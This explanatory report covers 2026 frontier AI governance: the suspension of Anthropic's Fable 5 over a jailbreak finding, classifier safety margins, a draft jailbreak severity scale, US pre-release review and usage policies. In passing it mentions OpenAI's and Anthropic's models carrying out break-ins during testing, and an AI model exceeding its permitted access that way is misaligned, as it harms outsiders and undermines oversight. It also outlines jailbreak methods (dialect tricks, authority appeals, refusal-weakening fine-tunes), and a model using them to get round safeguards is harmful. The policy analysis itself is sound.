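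Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have some weakness of this kind, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) gives theoretical support for the claim about safeguards, describing a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

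The company also tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. Freifeld's source close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release beforehand.

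Anthropic has better evidence than the government on how dangerous this particular finding is, though Anthropic produced most of that evidence itself and the government has not published a technical case in reply. The order was also a poor fit for the stated worry. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass, while a British hospital's security team would have lost the model. But some people thought Anthropic had invited the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

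*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a graded response. A government would first press for a patch, then for broader changes to the safeguards, then for access limited to people with verified identities, and for a public shutdown only in the most serious cases. In June, however, the shutdown came first. A new classifier, which is close to the mildest response on the list, eventually settled the dispute.

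### The safety margin and the new filter

Whether a bypass is dangerous depends partly on which requests the developer chose to block. Requests about computer security range from ordinary debugging, which is plainly harmless, to ransomware, which is plainly harmful. Penetration testing falls in between.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably innocent. If the blocking threshold were just before the first harmful request, any small mistake would let harm through. The probably innocent requests that the classifier blocks make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

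If a classifier has a wide safety margin, a user can bypass it and still get nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor, saying it involved routine defensive work that the classifier blocked only as a precaution. The argument is sound if the boundary between the margin and dangerous behaviour is where Anthropic says it is. Outsiders have to be able to check this, because otherwise a company could call any embarrassing bypass minor.

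A classifier with a wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more honest requests. In an invented example, 200 out of a million requests come from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier stops 180 of the 200 and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest requests, or about 10,000. With a wider margin, it stops 198 and wrongly blocks 3%, or about 30,000. Stopping 18 more attacks therefore means blocking about 20,000 more honest requests. That may be worthwhile if a single attack could disable a hospital, but may not be if the attacker could get the same answer from another model.

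Anthropic trained the new classifier it released in July on the behaviour described in Amazon's report, so the classifier's success rate of more than 99% applies only to that technique. Anthropic says that in the few cases the classifier misses, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

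Anthropic did not quantify the extra false alarms from the filter. By the company's reasoning, programmers were losing help with harmless work to stop the model from doing something that several weaker models did freely. The new filter is therefore easier to justify as a way to restore access to Fable 5 than as protection against attackers.

### A scale for the next jailbreak

Much of the June dispute was about severity, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure it. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

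Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. In an invented example, a researcher spends five months finding a way to make a model attack a widely used mail server. The method exposes one flaw that no public tool or other model can find, and it produces a working attack on the first attempt. The researcher tells only the developer.

| Criterion | What it measures | The invented finding | Score |
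|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level work with severe consequences, unavailable elsewhere | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | One flaw | 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Works at the first attempt | High |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, reported in confidence | 0 |

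Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the highest combined scores fall into CJS-4. This finding has two zeros, so it would start well below that level. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. One of Anthropic's listed reasons for raising it is a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, which fits this case exactly.

If somebody posted the technique online, discoverability would rise to its maximum. If another widely available model could find the same flaw, capability gain would fall to zero and scoring would stop at CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique was. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been serious, but the same output today doesn't help an attacker because every scanner detects the flaw.

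By this rule, Amazon's finding would probably also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of other models were right. The scale, which Anthropic drafted, thus supports Anthropic's side of its dispute with the government. The principle is still sensible, since switching off one model protects nobody if others will do the same thing. But it also means that if one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model are rated less severe, even though the world has become more dangerous.

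Resilient Cyber argues that an independent body should own the scale, because the companies that maintain it also make the models it rates. It also objects that the criteria leave out where the model is running, even though the same jailbreak matters much more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Software security has had a similar problem with its standard severity score, which US federal agencies no longer use to decide how quickly to fix flaws.

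CNAS proposes a different set of four criteria: how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, how many people can reproduce it, and whether it works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. It also recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other developers' models. Such testing would have helped in June, when the most important comparison with other models came from the company under investigation.

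### What a developer owes the customers who built on a model

On 12 June, businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had to do more than choose another model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool, automated agent and sales platform that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including any that reached the models under another name or through another supplier. Opus 4.8 was still available, but a company in a regulated industry might have had to repeat its tests and review its promises to customers before switching.

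What the developer owes these customers should depend on why it is withdrawing the model. The developer chooses when to retire a model, so it can give notice and run the old and new models side by side for a while. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement for large organisations, which can keep using some older models for a limited transition period. The first retirement of GPT-4o shows that consumers can need such a period too.

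Advance notice may be impossible in an emergency, and it could give attackers time to exploit a fault before the developer fixes it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers meet their obligations earlier, by stating in contracts that they may restrict or withdraw a model and by defining a fallback for customers whose own services affect people's safety. Afterwards, the developer should notify customers and provide a remedy, including at least a refund for service they paid for but did not receive.

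If a developer had to cover all its customers' lost business whenever it suspended a model, it would have a strong reason to leave a dangerous one running. It makes more sense to hold developers responsible for failing to prepare, for example by having no tested fallback, than for suspending the model. Customers also have some responsibility. A hospital that builds an essential service on one hosted model with no backup is taking a risk that the developer can reduce but can't remove.

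### Why none of this works on open weights

O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their proposal because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable on them. The developer can't impose a filter or an earlier version on existing copies, it has no central access to suspend, and retiring the model ends only the developer's own hosting and support. Users attached to GPT-4o could therefore have kept it if they had been able to download it.

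An open model can also create security problems for the developers of hosted ones. In another of the paper's scenarios, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use it to develop attacks on the filters of a stronger hosted model. The hosted model's developer can't fix the weaknesses fast enough. It considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but fears that attackers would break into their accounts, so it shuts the model down completely. It restores access only after using a copy of the leaked model to train better defences.

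Nobody in the scenario can correct the leaked model, so the only remaining option is to protect its potential targets. CNAS also recommends this when a jailbreak gives many people access to dangerous abilities.

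## Government review before wider release

The US government acted against Fable 5 three days after its public launch, when customers had already built the model into their work. Officials who examine a model before launch can avoid that kind of disruption and influence who gets the model first.

In voluntary testing, officials study the model, but the developer alone decides when to release it. Officials can also ask the developer to wait or to begin with fewer users, but the developer may lawfully refuse. Where a licence is required, releasing the model without one is illegal.

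| Form of review | What the government gains | If the developer refuses | Closest US case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Knowledge of the model | The model launches without a government test | Testing agreements with five developers |
| Request to delay | Time, and perhaps a say in who goes first | No legal penalty, but possible trouble elsewhere | The limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
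| Licence | Power to forbid the release | Civil or criminal penalties | The June order on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

These forms are harder to tell apart when the same officials have other powers over the developer. A tester who finds a serious fault will naturally ask for more time, and a company may not feel free to refuse an agency that could hurt it in other ways.

### The testing agreements

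The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, has agreements with five developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

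Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after release. Developers frequently supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what the model would do for someone who had bypassed every filter, though this doesn't show how hard the filters are to bypass. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

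This testing is voluntary. NIST also describes any resulting product changes as voluntary and mentions no power to delay a release. Outsiders learn little from the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier companies. CAISI has experience, with 40 evaluations, but we can't tell from that figure how often it found something that changed a release.

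### The executive order of 2 June

Officials concluded from Claude Mythos Preview that they needed a more regular arrangement. In May, Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described a draft order under which the government would ask developers to share their models with it at least 90 days before public release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that President Trump pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive. Under the order he signed on 2 June, the government asks for much less time.

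*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests for AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, consults other officials and then decides whether a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

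The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

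The order's 30 days come before release to trusted partners, but news reports often describe them as coming before public release, which can make the possible wait sound shorter than it is. If a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 September and uses the full period, the trusted partners get it on 1 October and the public gets it later, on a date the order doesn't set. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the order's terms.

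The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. The order also does not provide for a government verdict at the end of the 30 days or a procedure to follow if the testers find something alarming.

Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep the powers they already had, which another clause expressly preserves. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control law, against Anthropic.

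### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company with a strong model ready to launch. It had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House's science and technology office and the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI to stagger the release, Quartz (2026) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June and told staff about the limited launch the same day.

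The preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 partners and covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company started this way at the government's request and had told the government which partners were participating. In a staff memo reported by The Information, Altman described officials as "approving access customer by customer" throughout the preview. That is a much larger role than the announcement implies, since it could mean only that OpenAI informed officials of its choices.

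OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits as a short-term step and as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI's own tests gave some support to both sides. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but in the conditions tested it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore judged that Sol had not reached the critical level for cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor to search automatically for ways around the safeguards. Yet Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits,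 while producing about a third as much output. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

OpenAI had its own safety reason for starting with a limited preview. But it would probably have launched openly anyway, since Altman described the preview as "bad news" and a replacement for the open launch the company had planned.

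During the preview, CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz, Altman later said the officials involved were Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that the company made many changes during the process but that Altman did not detail them. Altman gave the government's testing qualified support.

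On 7 July OpenAI announced that all three models would go on general release two days later. It immediately began widening the preview to users worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The delay from preview to general release was 13 days.

A delay that short is worthwhile if the review catches a serious fault, but neither OpenAI nor the government has published enough to show whether this one did. The delay did little to help defenders. About 20 organisations had the model for less than two weeks before its wider release, whereas the first partners in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before Anthropic released a similar model to everyone.

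The two sides also disagreed about whether the administration had approved the release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing. The official was right about the law, which did not require OpenAI to wait, but Altman's memo is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was deciding alone. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* also cited a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

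### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests and the threshold are classified. The White House has also withheld the framework itself, although it is unclassified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

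The White House briefed companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among the attendees. But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. Accounts also differ on whether the leading labs had seen a draft. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed one. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans, who said just before the briefing that these companies had yet to see the details.

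Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources who were briefed on White House meetings about it. They told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Its wording seems broader than the order's, which mentioned only cyber capabilities.

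During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of government carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they plan to release. This makes the results more relevant to the public, because late changes to a model can alter its behaviour. It also means officials first see the model when the company has the most money and reputation at stake in its launch.

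The framework excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can correct or withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, so a review before release would be more useful for open models than for any others. The exclusion may be tolerable for now because open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, but it would matter a great deal if they caught up.

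Outsiders can't easily tell how the framework has applied to the major releases of the autumn, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The threshold is secret, and the order doesn't require anyone to announce that a model has reached it. How a company launches a model isn't a reliable clue either. It might restrict the model's cyber capabilities at first, as OpenAI did with Astra, because officials asked, because its own safety framework called for it, or both.

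CBS News reported that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued for the framework's release under the Freedom of Information Act.

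### Whether this amounts to licensing

While GPT-5.6 was still in preview, the journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the government was effectively licensing AI models. Lee took OpenAI's case as evidence that the government was setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

Conner makes the argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together work as a licensing system. In June the government showed that it could take an Anthropic model off the market, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit a launch. OpenAI agreed, knowing what had happened to Anthropic. Conner infers that every later request carries the same implicit threat, regardless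 of the order's wording.

The terms for lifting the controls on Anthropic's models are stronger evidence for this than the timing. Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments.

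On the same day, 30 June, Anthropic published its own promises. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the company would give government partners pre-release access to models that advance capabilities in security-sensitive areas, share jailbreaks and patterns of abuse quickly, and set aside resources for joint work. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* said this collaboration "probably looks like regulation to most of us".

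Anthropic may well have wanted much of this anyway, since it had tested models with CAISI for nearly two years and supports government power to block unsafe releases. But it made its promise about future models to an official who could switch off its current ones, so the promise was not voluntary in the same way as the 2024 agreement.

It is also reasonable to argue that "licensing" is the wrong word. No statute or rule makes it illegal to release a new model without approval. The export controls covered only foreigners' access to two models from one company. OpenAI's delay lasted 13 days and ended with a full release. The order sets no penalty for companies that decline to join the framework, though Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that those companies might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted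 partners.

American practice in 2026 is therefore best described as voluntary testing, plus requests to delay release that a company would be unwise to refuse. The controls on Anthropic were a licensing requirement, but the government imposed them under a different law and lifted them within three weeks. It will remain unclear how free developers are to refuse a request until one does so publicly.

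This arrangement is in one respect worse for a developer than a formal licence, because a licensing law would normally set out criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. OpenAI had none of these in June. US Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

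The lack of rules also makes favouritism hard to detect, and the public might never find out about it. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested go ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened.

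### What needs to stay secret

The critics mostly accept that a government should sometimes be able to act. The Center for American Progress concedes that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants that power to come with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

The security argument for reviewing models early is strong. A developer knows its model best, but the government knows more about foreign attackers and the weaknesses of its own networks, and it can't share much of what it knows. The Congressional Research Service likens frontier models to other technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and sensors, and notes that a review gives agencies time to look for offensive and defensive uses before the public gets the model. A developer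 about to launch a model also has a financial reason to read ambiguous test results optimistically, while a government official does not.

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July added to the case for government review. But they happened while the companies or their partners were testing models, and a review that begins when a model is nearly ready for release comes too late to prevent such accidents.

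The Congressional Research Service also sees ways the review could fail. Developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Collecting details of models and cyber threats in federal computer systems would also make those systems a more attractive target for spies.

The government has good reasons to hide the tests, but it could do so without keeping the whole framework secret. If the tests were public, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. These concerns don't apply to the steps of the process, the names of the offices that decide, or the qualifications for a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

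More than two dozen groups drew the same distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September, published as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay confidential but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public. The signers ranged from the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, so party loyalty doesn't explain the demand.

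They also argued that a framework known only to the largest AI companies would strengthen those companies at the expense of smaller and open-source labs, a complaint that Stan (2026) relays in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The complaint is partly right. If the leaked account is accurate, the framework exempts open models and less advanced systems, so the burden of the review falls on the large companies and most small ones have nothing to comply with. But secrecy hurts a company that is close to the frontier, because it has to plan a launch without knowing whether its model will qualify for review or what taking part would involve. The large labs can also influence rules that their competitors haven't read.

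A bank or security company that gets a new model weeks before its competitors gains an advantage, but nobody outside the process knows how to qualify for early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing early-access partners based on what they do.

It also objects that the NSA director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert would catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would add time and cost. The assessment would also be less independent of the Defense Department than of the companies, because the department holds contracts with these centres and oversees the NSA. Even so, giving a second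 group of experts access to the classified tests would be a considerable improvement, and the government would not have to make the tests public.

### The European Union

The European Union has legal authority over frontier models under its AI Act, which imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, as Levi and colleagues explain. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers. The Next Web reported in August that a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

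The EU rules are not a licensing system either, because a provider can release a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval. The Commission's main powers apply to models already on the market, while the American framework concentrates on the weeks before release. European developers and their customers can read the rules in advance, and a company can challenge a fine in court. However, a regulator that steps in after release may be too late to prevent the first harm, especially if people can download the model.

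The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may be the Commission's first major test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It had reportedly asked them by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission has no power over what a model does to outsiders while its developer is still testing it, although it can remove the same model from the European market for what it does to customers.

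## Usage policies and how they change after launch

Governments influence which models reach the public, but most of the rules people accept when they use a model come from its developer's usage policy. The terms of service or the model's licence include that policy, so using the model for a banned purpose breaches the contract even if the law allows it.

### What the rules cover

A typical policy consists mostly of bans on particular content or conduct. Anthropic's current policy forbids erotic chats, fake reviews, phishing and the promotion of eating disorders, among many other things. It also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

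Other bans depend on how the output will be used. Police may not use Claude to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, though they may use it for legal research. Nobody may use it to write software for aiming or firing a weapon. In either case, the output might look harmless, because a list of names or a few lines of geometry could serve many purposes. Anthropic says its bans do not exclude any entire industry, so a missile manufacturer could use Claude for payroll.

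Anthropic allows some sensitive uses only under certain conditions. For example, a clinic may use Claude to interpret a patient's test results, but a qualified person with authority to change the interpretation must review it before the patient receives it. The clinic must also tell the patient that AI was involved. If Claude controls equipment that could hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and the limits on its speed, force or dose must not depend on Claude.

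### How policies compare

The most detailed comparison of these policies, by Klyman, covers 30 developers, 19 of them based in the United States, as of April 2024. Klyman listed 127 distinct uses that at least one developer banned. Anthropic named 69 of them, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates 6.

| Banned category | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
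|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

These counts understate what the policies forbid, because they include only content that a policy names. All 30 policies banned illegal content, so the nine that did not name child abuse material still prohibited it. Klyman suggests that more policies named misinformation than child abuse material because some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that misinformation is often legal, so a developer that wants to ban it has to name it.

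The differences also matter to people who use several models. Amazon's cloud service sold models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the 127 entries. A customer who switched models within the service could therefore break a rule that the previous model's policy did not include. Klyman also found restrictions that protect the developer's business. Sixteen developers banned the use of their models to build a competing service, and another six specifically banned training other models on their outputs.

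Companies are now fairly open about what they forbid. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. All 13 published which uses they permit and prohibit. The companies averaged 69% on the questions about usage policies, but 29% on those about how people use the models and what effects the models have. Anthropic scored 100% on usage policies, OpenAI 60% and Meta 40%.

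The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This was partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions and stricter versions of some others, but some companies also disclosed less. In 2024 OpenAI described how human reviewers and automated systems looked for violations, and how repeated violations could lead to a warning, suspension or ban. In 2025 Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI gave much less detail, and mainly said that a model could decline to use its image generator if a request might break the rules.

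### Training, filters and bans

Developers begin enforcing their usage policies before launch. OpenAI removed some material that would violate its policy, such as certain erotic text, from GPT-4's training data, then trained the model to refuse requests for illicit advice. Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid categories of harm that correspond to its policy. After launch, classifiers can block some of what gets past this training.

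Neither training nor filters can fully enforce a usage policy. Klyman describes research in which people got models to break their developers' rules by writing in an uncommon dialect or appealing to authority. Customers can also weaken a hosted model's refusals by fine-tuning it on their own data. Neither method can enforce a rule about what happens outside the conversation, such as a requirement that a doctor review Claude's diagnosis before a patient sees it.

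Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 of the bans. It also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse material. An uploaded file matched the digital fingerprint of a known image in 12,614 of these reports.

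Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that users appealed. The share of all bans that were wrong may be lower, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed and they were probably the ones with the best cases. The total number of bans includes those for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, so it is a poor measure of how many people used Claude to do harm. The increase in bans could reflect more abuse, better detection or more fake accounts.

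Still, this is more than most developers had disclosed before. Klyman reports that in 2024 only 8 of 14 companies said whether users could appeal, and that Google said it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. The 2025 index replaced its questions about appeals and justifications with questions about how often companies enforce their rules and how the rules vary by region, so it does not show whether appeals have become more common.

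Strict enforcement can penalize researchers, who often have to break a rule to test a safeguard. Klyman cites a survey in which none of the seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately in such cases. A ban on self-harm content also does little to help a suicidal person who turns to a chatbot. Developers can reasonably hold users responsible for deliberately spreading such material, but protecting vulnerable users depends on how the model behaves.

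### Four kinds of change

A developer that revises its policy can tighten a rule, loosen it, make an exception or reword it. The easiest way to tell which has happened is to compare how the old and new texts treat a particular use. The rule is tighter if the new text forbids a use that the old one allowed, and looser if it allows a use that the old one forbade. An exception lifts a ban for a named group or purpose but otherwise leaves it in place. A rewording doesn't change which uses are allowed. OpenAI described its October 2025 revision of the rule on legal and medical advice as a rewording.

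One update can contain several kinds of change, so it is better to classify each rule than the whole document. Each interval in the table starts at the product's first public release.

| Change | Product and launch | Date of change | Interval | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its named ban on military use | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 10 January 2024 | 13 months | Loosening |
| Meta admits US defence users | Llama 2, July 2023 | 4 November 2024 | 15 months | Exception |
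| Anthropic excludes companies by ownership | Claude, March 2023 | 5 September 2025 | 30 months | Tightening |
| Anthropic narrows its ban on political content | Claude, March 2023 | 15 September 2025 | 30 months | Loosening |
| OpenAI promises rights holders control over characters | Sora 2, September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 3 days | Tightening |
| xAI limits the editing of images of people | Image editing on X, December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | About 3 weeks | Tightening |

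### OpenAI and Meta: two ways to admit the military

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. It no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which was part of a rewrite it said would make the policy clearer and more readable.

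OpenAI described the change as closer to a rewording than a loosening. A spokesperson told Verdict that the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It had not been clear whether the word "military" in the old policy ruled out such work. The ban on weapons remained, including for the military.

The texts don't support that description. On any ordinary reading, the old policy would have forbidden an army from using ChatGPT to process its procurement orders, and the new one allows it. The rule against weapons may have become slightly stricter, because it now named their use as well as their development. But the change loosened the policy overall, and the rewritten version stated a general preference for giving users "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", as The Independent's *OpenAI* reported.

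Whether the change was a bad one is harder to say. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had co-written a paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new text put legality ahead of safety. She warned that biased and inaccurate models could add to civilian casualties. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argued that a company can't separate a weapon from the command systems around it and then claim no part in its use. Her argument is a strong objection to helping with military operations but a weak one to helping DARPA find bugs in public software. OpenAI could have explicitly permitted the DARPA work and kept the wider ban.

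Meta did something similar ten months later. The usage policy for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military and warfare uses. On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, announced that Llama would be available to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta later extended access to several close US allies. A few days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta called that use unauthorised, but the report showed that the ban had not prevented it.

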